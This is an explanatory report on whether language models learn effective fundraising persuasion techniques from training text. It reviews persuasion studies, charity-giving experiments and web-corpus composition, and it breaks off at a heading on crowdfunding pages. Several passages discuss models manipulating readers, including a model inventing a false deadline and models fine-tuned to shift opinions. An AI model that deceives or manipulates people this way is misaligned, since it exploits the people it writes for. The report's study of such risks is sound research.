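# Do language models learn effective persuasion techniques from the text they are trained on?

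## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write text that changes people's opinions and gets them to give money. How persuasive they are compared with people depends on the model and the setting. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies of models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, with 17,422 participants, and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between models and human writers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found them more persuasive than champion debaters.

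In two experiments, charity appeals written by models raised slightly more money than appeals written by people. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, who reported the result in April 2026, suggest one possible reason in their paper's general discussion. Models may have absorbed persuasion techniques from millions of fundraising appeals, news articles and advocacy pieces, including how writers combine urgency, social proof and emotional stories when they ask for help. Even a skilled human writer, they argue, has only a "comparatively narrow personal repertoire". They did not test this training-text explanation, and they call the reasons for their result "still speculative". They also list two other explanations, either of which could be true at the same time. Models may write more fluent and polished prose, which readers find more credible, or they may make better use of moral and emotional language.

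The idea is older than that paper. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of persuasion and deception by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) proposed that models could learn to mimic argument, rhetoric and emotional language from persuasive writing in their training data. They listed this first among many mechanisms, including wide factual knowledge, low cost, some ability to reason about what other people think, and training that directly rewards persuasion.

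A model could learn which persuasion techniques fundraisers commonly use without learning which ones work. The 2026 version of the explanation holds only if the model has learned both.

### Urgency, social proof and narrative framing

The examples here are from an invented charity, Clearwell, which repairs village wells. Urgency means telling people that help must come now because of a deadline, a shortage or an emergency: "The drilling rig leaves the district on Friday, so we need the last £2,000 by Thursday night." Social proof, which some studies call "norms", means citing what other people do or approve of as a reason to do the same: "More than 4,000 people in your city gave to Clearwell last year." Narrative framing means presenting the cause through a story, usually about one identified person, instead of through figures or argument: "Amina is nine, and every morning she walks two hours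 to fetch water before school."

A reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether urgency is honest. A Friday deadline is a good reason to act this week if the rig is leaving then, but a lie if the rig stays in the district all year. Jones and Bergen distinguish rational persuasion, which works openly through reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They treat deception, the creation of false beliefs, as a kind of manipulation, and this includes a false deadline. Other cases are less clear, such as a real campaign deadline that makes no difference to the wells, and Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no sharp boundary between the two. The distinction matters more than usual with language models, because a model that has learned urgency as a pattern of wording can add a deadline without having been given one.

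The best-known list of such techniques comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on persuasion and AI, gives his original six principles: reciprocation (returning favours), consistency with past commitments, social proof, liking, authority and scarcity. *The Science of Persuasion*, on Cialdini's website Influence at Work, adds a seventh, unity, which is the pull of a shared identity. Social proof is on the list. Urgency overlaps only partly with scarcity, the extra value people place on what is limited. A matching grant that runs out on Friday is scarce, but a flood is urgent even though only help is in short supply. Narrative framing is not on the list. A story about a sympathetic child may draw on liking, but research on stories has mostly developed separately, around the idea that readers who are absorbed in a narrative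 argue with it less.

### Pretraining, post-training and base models

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a stretch of text. The training software then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(token | all preceding tokens) over the whole corpus. The open models tested in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had each learned from between 2.4 and 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula doesn't include whether a text achieved its purpose. Token for token, a fundraising letter that nobody answered counts as much as one that paid for a hospital wing. A model can therefore learn what works from pretraining only if the text gives some clue, for instance because someone reports the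 results or because people copy successful letters, which makes them more common.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then collect ratings or comparisons of its answers and train it to produce answers more like the preferred ones. These ratings reflect how readers react, which the pretraining formula does not, but raters normally judge whether an answer is helpful, not whether it changed their minds. Researchers can also post-train for persuasion itself. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. They also built a model to select, from a dozen or more candidate replies, the one it predicted would shift the other person's opinion most.

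A base model has been through pretraining only. It continues text and does not reliably follow requests, so the best way to get a charity appeal from it is to supply the opening lines of one. Base models therefore give the clearest evidence of what pretraining taught, but they are hard to use in experiments with live conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues addressed this by lightly training their open models on the same 100,000 sample dialogues before testing them. Some papers use "base" more broadly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues apply it to any model without persuasion training, even one that has had other post-training. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, use it for a version of Llama, Meta's open model, that had already learned to follow instructions.

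### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

A persuasive effect is the average outcome among people who received a message minus the average among people in a control group who did not. Suppose people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100. If those who read an argument average 53 and the control group averages 47, the effect is 6 points. Researchers assign people to the groups at random so that the message is the only systematic difference between them.

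Studies use different control groups. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, an experiment with 25,982 US adults, the control group gave its opinion without reading anything. Dalmiere and colleagues gave theirs a neutral text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had theirs chat with ChatGPT about something other than politics, which controls for the effect of having a conversation. Some studies report the difference between the groups in standard deviations (Cohen's *d* or Hedges' *g*), so that results from different scales can be combined.

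An easier but weaker method is to ask people how convincing they found a text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), separates direct outcomes, such as a changed attitude or a choice, from proxies such as these ratings. Hölbling and colleagues warn that ratings of a message may overstate its influence. For example, people can admire an appeal for money without giving any.

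None of these control groups is quite right for a question about techniques. To learn how much a deadline adds to an appeal's persuasiveness, for example, a researcher has to compare the same appeal with and without the deadline.

### What the explanation needs

The training-text explanation consists of at least six claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

For the claim to hold, the techniques have to work in randomised trials, preferably ones in which people give their own money. An appeal that includes a deadline, mentions many other donors or tells a child's story should raise more than a matching appeal that doesn't. Trials that find no gain, or a loss, would count against this. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg cite the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues as evidence that such techniques work, but it cannot show this because its twelve comparisons set model-written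 messages against human-written ones, and none measured donations. Support has to come from the older research on charitable giving.

The training text also has to contain persuasion techniques and signs of which ones worked. It is easy to believe that the techniques are there, and researchers can check by counting appeals in open corpora. Whether the text also shows which ones worked is harder to establish. In a project that Dalmiere and colleagues describe, researchers searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs by the same author, similar in content and close in time, that received very different numbers of likes. Such pairs give a usable sign of what worked, but the researchers had to build the dataset deliberately. If fundraising letters mostly appear in the training corpus without any record of what they raised, models have had far less to learn from than the amount of text suggests.

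If models learn effective persuasion techniques from their training text, they should be able to recognise the techniques and tell which ones work. One test of recognition is whether a model marks the same sentences as social proof that trained people do. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and found that they could detect the rhetorical strategy a persuader was using. This is consistent with models having internal representations of rhetoric, but it doesn't show that they use those representations when they write. A model could also label techniques perfectly without knowing which ones work, so that needs a separate test, such as showing the model two appeals and checking whether it can predict better than chance which raised more money.

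A model could also know a technique and never use it, so the evidence here is how often urgency, social proof and stories appear in model-written appeals compared with human appeals for the same cause. If models rarely used these techniques, the explanation would be doubtful even if they knew them. The counts depend heavily on how techniques are labelled, though. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), a study of persuasion techniques in everyday chatbot conversations, gives the example of a chatbot telling a depressed student that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode, and classes this as social proof. The statement tells the student that they are not alone, but it hardly offers those people as an example to follow. Poungpeth and colleagues also caution that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message persuades.

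The explanation depends most on the claim that the techniques themselves persuade people. Correlation can't establish this, since appeals with more social proof may also be better written, so a test has to vary the technique while holding everything else constant. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues came close by randomly assigning models one of eight strategies, including storytelling, and comparing the results with a plain instruction to be persuasive. But even that changes several things at once, because a model told to tell a story will probably also offer fewer facts. A tighter test would take successful model-written appeals, remove the deadline or the story, and see whether their advantage over human writers shrinks. If it did not shrink, the techniques would not be the reason for the advantage.

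Finally, a model's repertoire of techniques has to be wider than one person's. A fair test needs many appeals from the same person and the same amount of text from the model. If each person uses only a few techniques, pooling the work of a hundred people would hide that. The wider repertoire also has to make the model more persuasive. A short appeal has room for only one or two techniques, so the benefit would have to come from choosing well among many.

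It is also unclear which training stage supplies the skill. "Trained on vast corpora" suggests pretraining, but Jones and Bergen give three sources of persuasive behaviour: examples in the pretraining data, direct reward during later training, and instructions in the prompt that the model has learned to follow. Poungpeth and colleagues found that models from different developers favour different techniques, and attributed this to training data and post-training together. That is reasonable, but the models differ in both, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. Better evidence would come from comparing a base model with its own post-trained version on the same appeals, or two models pretrained with and without fundraising text. If base models wrote weak appeals and only post-training made them good, that would be evidence against pretraining as the source, but not proof, since post-training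 might bring out an ability the model already had.

### Why persuading well is not enough

Language models' success at persuasion does not show that they learned it from the enormous amount of persuasive writing in their training data, because other explanations predict the same success. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared models with people who had a financial incentive to sway quiz-takers, and suggests from the wording of the messages that the models were more persuasive because they expressed more conviction. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues looked for the same effect in their own conversations, but adjusting for hedges and emphatic words did not reduce the models' advantage.

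The researchers found that volume was a stronger candidate explanation. In their political conversations, the models averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. After coaching, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 percentage points. When the researchers held a model to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished (0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way). The number of fact-checkable claims it made also fell, from about 37 a conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims closely tracked the size of the persuasive effect.

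This is good evidence that the models' lead in those conversations came from quantity and not from a better command of rhetoric. But the limit changed length, speed and number of claims together, so their effects can't be separated. The slowed-down model still matched coached championship debaters, so it was very persuasive for its length, perhaps because of techniques it had learned from text. The models' facts also came largely from training text. Jones and Bergen list access to information as a separate mechanism from persuasive language, and the distinction matters because the training corpus could contribute far more through facts than through rhetorical technique. Volume can hardly explain the donation result that prompted the training-text explanation, because those model-written appeals averaged only 36 words.

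## Do urgency, social proof and stories make people give?

The training-text explanation assumes that urgency, social proof and stories raise money when fundraisers use them. Researchers have tested this for more than twenty years by changing a sentence or two in an appeal and comparing the donations. The effects they have found are weaker than the techniques' reputation suggests.

### Telling donors what others gave

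The best-known trial of social proof took place in 2003 at a public radio station on the US East Coast. In *A Field Experiment in Charitable Contribution*, Shang and Croson (2009) had the people answering calls during two fund drives read out an extra sentence before asking for a pledge. It truthfully told the caller that another member had contributed $75, $180 or $300. A control group heard no such sentence. A sticky note covered the wording on the pledge form, so the person answering did not know which version they had until it was time to read it.

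Among the 538 callers analyzed, those who heard about the $300 gift pledged $119.70 on average, 12% more than the control group's $106.72. Only one person in the $300 group pledged exactly $300, but 41% chose the station's $120 gift level, compared with 32% of the control group. Mentioning $75, the median gift the year before, made no difference, and the $180 result was significant in some analyses but not in others. The estimated effect of mentioning $300 also depends on a few very large pledges. The effect is about $40 in an ordinary regression and about $11 in one that gives less weight to outliers.

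Mentioning the $300 gift worked reliably only on new members, who probably had less idea of what a normal gift was. *Social Influences in Giving*, Croson and Shang's account for fundraisers, reports that it raised their average pledge by 29%. They did not seem to resent it later, since 32% of the new members who heard about the gift renewed the next year, compared with 12% of those who heard nothing. A 2015 replication found no effect, but most of its donors were renewing members, so it conflicts less with the original result than it seems to.

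Every caller in the radio trial had already phoned to give, so the trial shows that social proof can change how much people give but provides little evidence about whether they give. Shang and Croson describe an earlier experiment that tested this, in which Frey and Meier asked students to contribute to two charitable funds when they paid their tuition. The students read one of two accurate figures for the share of others who had contributed. Of those who read 64%, 77% gave, compared with 74.7% of those who read 46%. The difference became statistically significant only after Frey and Meier adjusted for each student's past giving.

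Social proof can also reduce donations. Croson and Shang (2008), in *The impact of downward social information on contribution decisions*, told renewing radio members about another donor whose gift was either larger or smaller than their own the year before. People moved towards the figure in both directions. In the mail campaign, a higher figure raised gifts by an average of $12 compared with the previous year, and a matching figure raised them by $5.45. A lower figure cut them by $24, about twice the gain from a higher one. A mass mailing that cites a single typical gift can therefore lead its most generous readers to give less than they otherwise would have.

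Citing a very large gift can discourage some people from giving. Croson and Shang found that the best figure to cite was between the 90th and 95th percentiles of past gifts, and that higher figures reduced giving. In an experiment with 376 participants, Sabato (2025), in *Thinking of norms—or being told what they are*, found that a high reference amount made people less willing to donate, but those who did donate gave more. *The Effect of Social Information on Giving from Lapsed Donors*, a field experiment run by a large nonprofit, found the same pattern in people who had stopped giving.

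The two effects can cancel out, because the money an appeal raises is the number of donors multiplied by the average gift. Suppose Clearwell, the invented well charity, sends 1,000 letters and 10% of recipients give £20 each, which raises £2,000. If mentioning a large gift raises the average to £24 but lowers the share of donors to 8%, the letters raise £1,920. Researchers who measured only the average gift would wrongly conclude that the technique had worked.

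*Social Norms and Charitable Giving* (Chapman, Spence and colleagues, 2026) combined 113 samples with 100,469 people from 22 countries and found a correlation of r = .18 between social norms and giving. Norms therefore account for about 3% of the variation in giving (.18 squared). But the effect appeared only in published studies and in studies that were not preregistered, where the researchers had not publicly committed to a hypothesis and analysis in advance.

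The link was also stronger for beliefs about what people ought to do than for facts about what others do. It was stronger for the norms of friends and family than for those of other groups, and for norms people already held than for norms presented to them. "More than 4,000 people in your city gave to Clearwell last year" is the weaker type in all three comparisons.

### Deadlines

*Now or never! The effect of deadlines on charitable giving* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2017) reports the largest of these deadline trials, with about 53,000 past donors to the Danish charity DanChurchAid. According to Aarhus University's *Longer deadlines make people donate more money*, about 20,300 people received an email with a deadline of three days, ten days or the first of the next month, and about 33,000 received a text message with a deadline of midnight the next day, three days or the first of the next month.

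The length of the deadline had no effect on how likely people were to give. Damgaard and Gravert observed that people gave immediately or not at all. If donors behave this way, a tight deadline can do little, because it hurries people who intend to give later, and few people who put off giving ever give. According to the university's headline, longer deadlines also brought in more money, which is the opposite of what fundraisers hope for when they write "only 24 hours left".

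The trial has two weaknesses as a test of urgency. Everyone received a deadline, so it compares tight deadlines with loose ones but has no group without a deadline. The email's subject line also didn't mention the deadline, so people who never opened the email didn't see it, which would dilute any effect.

A New Zealand experiment did include a group without a deadline. Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021) invited people by letter to complete an online survey for charity, and gave them one week, one month or no deadline. Third Sector, a magazine for charities, reports that the letters went to 3,276 people drawn at random from the electoral roll, and that each completed survey earned $10 for World Vision or the Salvation Army. Responses were lowest with the one-month deadline and highest with no deadline. Knowles and colleagues suggest that people given a month feel free to put the task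 off, and some then forget it. A short deadline avoids that problem, and so does leaving the deadline out. The participants gave five minutes of their time rather than money, so the result may not apply to donations.

The two trials suggest that adding a deadline to an ordinary appeal is unlikely to bring in more donors. Neither tested a matching offer that expires, such as "every pound doubled until Friday", which may do well because of the doubling, the deadline, or both. They also didn't cover real emergencies such as floods or earthquakes, when donors already know from the news that help is needed quickly.

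### One person's story

The argument that stories increase giving rests mostly on the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one particular person than to many people described in numbers. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, found this effect without using a story. In their laboratory, participants were more willing to compensate people who lost money if the losers had already been determined than if they were about to be, though participants learned nothing personal about the losers in either case.

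The classic study of charity appeals is *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). The researchers paid participants $5 for a short survey about technology, then studied their donations to identified and statistical victims (The Decision Lab, *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*). They argued that most donors act on an immediate feeling rather than calculate how much good their money will do, and that an identifiable victim is more likely to arouse sympathy than a statistical one. People who were taught about this difference gave less to the identified victim and no more to the statistical ones, so total giving fell.

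Later analyses suggest that the identifiable victim effect is very small or absent. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effects from 22 experiments found an average correlation of r = .05. The three studies with the most statistical power found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants (r = .004). Maier and colleagues then reanalysed the same studies with a method that corrects for publication bias and estimated r = .002, with an interval from 0 to .004. The data were about 15 times more probable if the effect did not exist than if it did.

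Maier and colleagues also tried to reproduce the 2007 result, using hypothetical donations. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their attempt as failed. The difference between identified and statistical victims explained almost none of the variation in donations (ηp² = .000, with an upper limit of .003). In related work from 2005, Kogut and Ritov reported that giving victims names and faces increased donations more for one sick child than for a group of eight. But when 1,835 Americans read a close version of their scenario, neither the number of children nor their identification had the predicted effect.

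Both replications used hypothetical money, which weakens their evidence. In the sick-children experiment, participants said how much of an imaginary $5 they would donate, and the average was about $3. So many chose the full amount that there might have been little room for a real difference to appear. Such studies alone would leave it reasonable to believe in the effect, but Lake (2026) reports that it has failed in field experiments too. That report, *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, covers a working paper led by René Bekkers, who studies philanthropy at VU Amsterdam.

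The results may conflict partly because each experiment compares one particular story with one particular set of figures. *Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions worldwide*, a preprint based on an online game, varied the scenarios for 257,000 participants in 203 countries. Its abstract reports that the identifiable victim effect differed substantially between scenarios and often reversed. Bekkers (2026), in *PREreview of Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions*, points out that the players chose to take part and that almost all their choices cost them nothing. Only 18,820 decisions came from the first three weeks, when the game offered two $1,000 rewards. The game therefore can't show how much money a story would raise, but it does show that a researcher who tests a single pair of texts could easily find a large effect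 or the opposite one.

A name and a photograph also give readers less than a story does. Cryder and colleagues (2013) note that appeals about one person usually contain more detail than appeals about many, often including the person's name, appearance and specific plight, while a group is described only in general terms. Some of the early successes may therefore have come from the detail rather than the focus on one person. A failure to find an effect of names and photographs also does not rule out that a well-told story raises money. Replications of the identifiable victim effect are strong evidence against the idea that picking out one person is enough, but weaker evidence against storytelling.

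### Why the published effects are too large

Publication bias can make a very small effect look convincing. Suppose a technique really raises donations by 0.1 standard deviations, and many teams test it with 50 people in each group. The standard error of each estimate is about √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, so a gain is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 0.39. If journals print only significant gains, every printed estimate will be at least about four times the true effect. A meta-analysis that averages these studies will give a precise estimate that is much too large. Preregistration and registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results, reduce the problem, so it is a bad sign for social proof that Chapman and colleagues found no effect in preregistered or unpublished work.

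Errors in the analysis seem to bias results in the same direction. Lake reports that Bekkers's team automatically checked the statistics in papers on giving and found at least one error in 46% of them. In 13% the error changed whether a result counted as significant, and 70% of those errors favoured the researchers' own hypothesis. Fewer than 1% of publications on giving are replications. About 60% of these reached the same conclusion as the original study, but they consistently found weaker effects.

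One-off gifts in experiments are also a distorted measure of real giving. Participants who have just received $5 from a researcher are giving away money they didn't have ten minutes earlier, and they have usually read the appeal because the task required it. Real donors have other uses for their money and can throw the letter away unopened, so a sentence that raises a participant's gift from $2 to $3 may have no effect on them. Hypothetical gifts are even easier to make, and Bekkers argues in his review of the online game that choices without consequences probably overstate people's generosity.

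Surveys also mislead because a correlation between a belief and giving doesn't show that the belief causes people to give. A meta-analysis by Hornsey, Spence and Chapman in *Nature Communications* examined whether people give more to charities they consider effective. The correlation with giving was large (r = .42) in studies that measured people's beliefs, but close to zero (r = .03, with an interval from −.10 to .17) in studies that changed how effective a charity appeared. The same could be true of norms, since people who give may come to believe that others do too.

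### How the techniques compare with other ways to raise money

Saeri and colleagues (2022), in *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, reviewed 21 systematic reviews covering 1,339 studies and more than two million participants. They estimated an average effect of r = .08 (interval .03 to .12) across all interventions, but were not certain that this was the true figure. They listed emphasizing individual beneficiaries among the measures with the most robust evidence.

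Bekkers's 2026 working paper, which examined which techniques hold up in replication, lists appeals using identified victims among those that don't. This is easy to reconcile with the conclusion of the review of reviews, because such a review inherits whatever bias the underlying reviews contain, and the evidence against identified victims was still incomplete by 2022. The newer paper is the better guide, although it is a preprint and relies on few replications.

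According to that audit, the most dependable ways to raise money are asking people directly, especially face to face, and lowering the cost of giving through matched funding or tax relief. Shang and Croson cite an experiment in which a match raised average contributions from $7.85 to $20.55, which is about the same dollar gain as their $300 sentence produced but a far larger one in proportion. "Unit asking", which prompts donors to think about helping one person before they decide how many to help, also holds up, so attention to a single beneficiary may help even without the usual story. Messages like "most people give X" have far weaker effects, or none, when other researchers retest them.

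Most of the methods at the top of this list are not writing techniques. A writer can only announce a matching grant that the charity already has. If wording matters as little as these trials suggest, knowing the three techniques gives any writer, human or machine, only a small advantage. That does not rule out the training-text explanation, because the advantage that Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg reported for model-written appeals was small too. But the explanation cannot assume that models learned techniques that each reliably bring in more money.

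Of the three techniques, only social proof has been shown to work, and only in a narrow setting. New donors who have already decided to give will give more when they hear about another donor's real gift that is large but not extravagant. The best evidence for this comes from one radio station. Studies have not shown that deadlines increase giving, or that stories about one identified person generally do.

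## How much persuasive writing do models train on, and does it show what worked?

Language models get most of their training text from the web, which is full of advertising, opinion and advocacy. Researchers have measured roughly how much of this persuasive writing there is, but their categories are too broad to separate out fundraising. Evidence of which appeals succeeded is much scarcer in the training text. This is a serious problem for the idea that models learn effective persuasion from that text, because pretraining teaches them which techniques are common, and a common technique may work poorly.

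### Advertising, opinion and news

In linguistics, a "register" is a kind of text defined by its purpose and situation, such as a recipe, a news report or a sales page. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) studied the registers of the English pages in HPLT v2, a large open collection of web pages. An automatic classifier had labelled each page with one register, several, or none if nothing fitted.

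Informational Persuasion, the class for advertisements and commercial sites, holds about 421 billion tokens, or about 14.8% of the roughly 2,849 billion in the nine main classes. Opinion, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and religious sermons, holds about 416 billion (14.6%). News, which is part of a larger class called Narrative, holds about 404 billion (14.2%). These shares are approximate because some pages have more than one label and others have none.

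Persuasive writing, loosely defined, may therefore fill more than a quarter of the corpus. Most of it probably sells or reviews products. A page listing a washing machine's dimensions counts as Informational Persuasion, but a model would learn little from it about asking for money.

Myntti and colleagues then trained a separate small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of each register. They tested the models on nine standard benchmarks of multiple-choice questions about science, general knowledge, everyday physics and social situations. The model trained on the full mix of registers averaged 45.7%, compared with 44.7% for the one trained only on opinion, 41.8% for news and 39.3% for Informational Persuasion. Only the models trained on song lyrics and machine-translated text did worse than the one trained on advertising, which scored below random guessing on one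 set of science exam questions.

None of these benchmarks measures persuasion, so the results can't show that opinion pieces teach a model to persuade or that advertisements fail to. A model trained on advertisements might write excellent advertisements and still do badly on science questions. Myntti and colleagues make a similar point about lyrics, noting that a model trained on them was bound to score badly because no benchmark tests poetry.

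The scores matter because developers often choose training text by how much it improves a model's results on benchmarks like these. If advertising lowers those results, developers have a good reason to discard it.

### What quality filters remove

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how filtering changes a training corpus. They started with 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with duplicates and obvious junk already removed. They trained a classifier to sort the pages into 24 formats and then applied two widely used quality filters. FineWeb-Edu selects pages that score highly for educational value. DCLM-fasttext selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Each filter kept about 30 billion tokens.

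The table gives the share of tokens in some of the formats, in percent.

| Page format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Spam and short ads | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Organizations' news and announcements | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Organizations' "about" pages | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Essays, editorials and other nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
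| Tutorials | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

Both filters sharply reduce the share of product pages and advertising in the corpus. They also discard 85% of the corpus, so the amount of this text falls even more than its share. After DCLM-fasttext, less than 4% of the original product-page text is left.

The effect on charity appeals is harder to work out because none of the 24 formats is meant for them. An appeal on a charity's website might count as an organization's announcement, part of an "about" page, or even a product page. DCLM-fasttext removes about 97% of the text in the first two formats, while FineWeb-Edu lowers their shares only slightly. How many charity web pages a model trains on could therefore depend on which filter its developer used.

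Filtering removes a larger share of advertising than of advocacy. Either filter roughly doubles the share of essays and editorials. FineWeb-Edu also roughly doubles the share of tutorials and more than triples the share of academic writing. A filtered corpus therefore has fewer examples of selling and more of the kinds of text that might explain how selling works, although only a tiny part of academic writing is about persuasion.

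### How many fundraising appeals are there?

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg referred to "millions" of fundraising appeals. Neither Myntti and colleagues nor Wettig and colleagues counted fundraising separately, so their figures can't confirm the number.

A corpus of 15 trillion tokens could plausibly include three million fundraising letters. At 400 tokens each, they would come to 1.2 billion tokens, or 0.008% of the corpus. Even if filtering removed nine-tenths of them, 300,000 would remain, probably more than any fundraiser reads in a lifetime. But charities send many appeals by post or email, and these reach a web corpus only if someone puts them online.

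Anyone with enough computing power could count the persuasive writing directly. Wettig and colleagues released their labelled corpus and classifiers, and they suggest dividing the categories further. The count would cover only open corpora, since the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude don't publish the make-up of theirs.

### How often real appeals use pressure

Political fundraising gives some idea of what a large collection of appeals in training data would contain. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023) analysed more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organizations in the 2020 US election cycle, and measured six tactics for getting people to open an email. Three deceive people through how the email appears in the inbox, for example by making it look like part of an ongoing conversation. The other three, which include sensational clickbait and urgency,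 rely on curiosity and pressure. The median active sender used the deceptive tactics 5% of the time and the other three 37% of the time.

Arunesh Mathur, Angelina Wang and colleagues did an earlier count of about 100,000 emails. The median sender used at least one of the six tactics 43% of the time, according to *New research project reveals manipulative practices in political emails*, an announcement by the German social science institute GESIS.

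These figures combine urgency with other tactics, so they don't show how often the emails claimed that a deadline was near. The six tactics are also ways to get people to open an email, not ways to ask for money inside it. Political campaigns differ from charities too, because they have a real deadline on election day and may care less about whether donors still think well of them two years later.

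Still, training on emails like these would constantly expose a model to pressure tactics, some of them dishonest. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* also mentions misleading claims about matched donations in the body of the emails, which a model in pretraining could not distinguish from true ones.

The whole collection is online, so it may be in some models' training data. It also contains a weak sign of what worked. Many senders ran A/B tests, sending different versions of an email to different people and comparing the results. If they then sent the winning version to the rest of their list, successful wording would be more common in the collection. But if they chose the winner by how many people opened the email, the collection would mainly show which subject lines get people to open emails.

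### A common technique can be a poor one

The quantity that pretraining lowers is the model's loss. Suppose that at some point in an appeal, a writer can turn to urgency, to a story or to social proof. If writers choose these with frequencies q₁, q₂ and q₃, and the model gives them probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the average loss at that point is

L = −(q₁ log p₁ + q₂ log p₂ + q₃ log p₃).

This is smallest when each p equals the matching q, meaning the model's probabilities match how often writers use each technique, regardless of how much money the technique raises.

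An invented example shows how much this matters. Imagine a corpus of 1,000 appeals, each with the same number of readers. Of these, 600 use urgency and persuade 2% of their readers to give. Another 300 tell a story and persuade 3%, and the last 100 use social proof and persuade 4%. (The rates are made up, and real techniques differ much less.) A model that copies these shares will write appeals that persuade, on average,

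0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 3% + 0.1 × 4% = 2.5%

of readers. A writer who knew the success rates would use social proof every time and persuade 4%.

Pretraining would push a model away from that better strategy. With natural logarithms, the model that copies the shares has a loss of about 0.90. A model that gave social proof a probability of 90%, and the other two techniques 5% each, would be a much better fundraiser, but its loss would be about 2.71. Because it would be much worse at predicting the next token, further training on this corpus would make it a mediocre fundraiser again.

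### When people copy what works

How common a technique is depends partly on how well it works. Fundraisers imitate letters that did well, so effective techniques should become more common over time, and a model that only copied how often each technique appears would benefit.

This does happen in the example, but slowly. Suppose that fundraisers write 1,000 new appeals, copying each old one in proportion to the number of gifts it brought in. The new shares are proportional to 0.6 × 2, 0.3 × 3 and 0.1 × 4, which gives 48% urgency, 36% stories and 16% social proof. The average success rate rises from 2.5% to only about 2.7%, and urgency is still the most common technique even though it is the least effective. After six rounds of copying, the average would reach about 3.6%.

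The gain from a round of copying equals the variance of the success rates divided by their average, which in the example is 0.45 / 2.5 = 0.18 percentage points. Copying adds very little when the techniques have similar success rates. If the rates were 2.4%, 2.5% and 2.6% instead of 2%, 3% and 4%, the first round would add only about 0.002 points. The trials of deadlines, stories and social proof suggest that real differences are closer to this second case.

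In practice, fundraisers don't always copy the appeals that raised the most. Most never see how much another organization's letter raised, and a small charity may imitate a famous one because it is famous. Old appeals also stay online, so a corpus mixes the latest appeals with earlier ones.

Developers then remove some of the remaining evidence of what worked by deleting duplicate pages from the training data. This is normal practice, and Myntti and colleagues and Wettig and colleagues both used deduplicated corpora. If 500 charities paste the same successful paragraph into otherwise identical pages, a model may see it only once. Deduplication removes less of this evidence when fundraisers borrow a technique but write their own words, because the software doesn't treat those pages as duplicates.

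How often a technique appears still gives some information about whether it works. Techniques that drive donors away probably fall out of use, and a model that writes like the average professional fundraiser will avoid many of an amateur's mistakes. That may be enough to outperform the people who write appeals in experiments, if they are mostly amateurs, but it wouldn't show that the model has learned which technique works best.

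### What a printed result adds

Some web pages show an appeal together with its result. A model can learn from these pages how an appeal's wording relates to its result, and it could use what it learned when asked for "an appeal that raised a lot of money".

How much this helps depends on what the result records. Suppose each copy of an appeal in the invented corpus came with a note about whether one reader gave. The three techniques would make up 48%, 36% and 16% of the copies that led to a gift, the same shares as after one round of copying. A model that imitated only those copies would again persuade about 2.7% of readers, because urgency is so common that it accounts for nearly half of all gifts.

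Totals are far more useful. If every appeal went to 1,000 people and the page gave the number of gifts, an appeal using urgency would bring in about 20 gifts and one using social proof about 40. Among appeals with more than 35 gifts, about 62% would use social proof and almost none would use urgency. A model that imitated these successful appeals would persuade about 3.6% of readers. To reach 4%, it would also have to compare the techniques' success rates.

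In the example, appeals differ only in technique. Real appeals also differ in their cause, their audience and how well known the asker is, and any of these can matter more than technique.

### Crowdfunding pages

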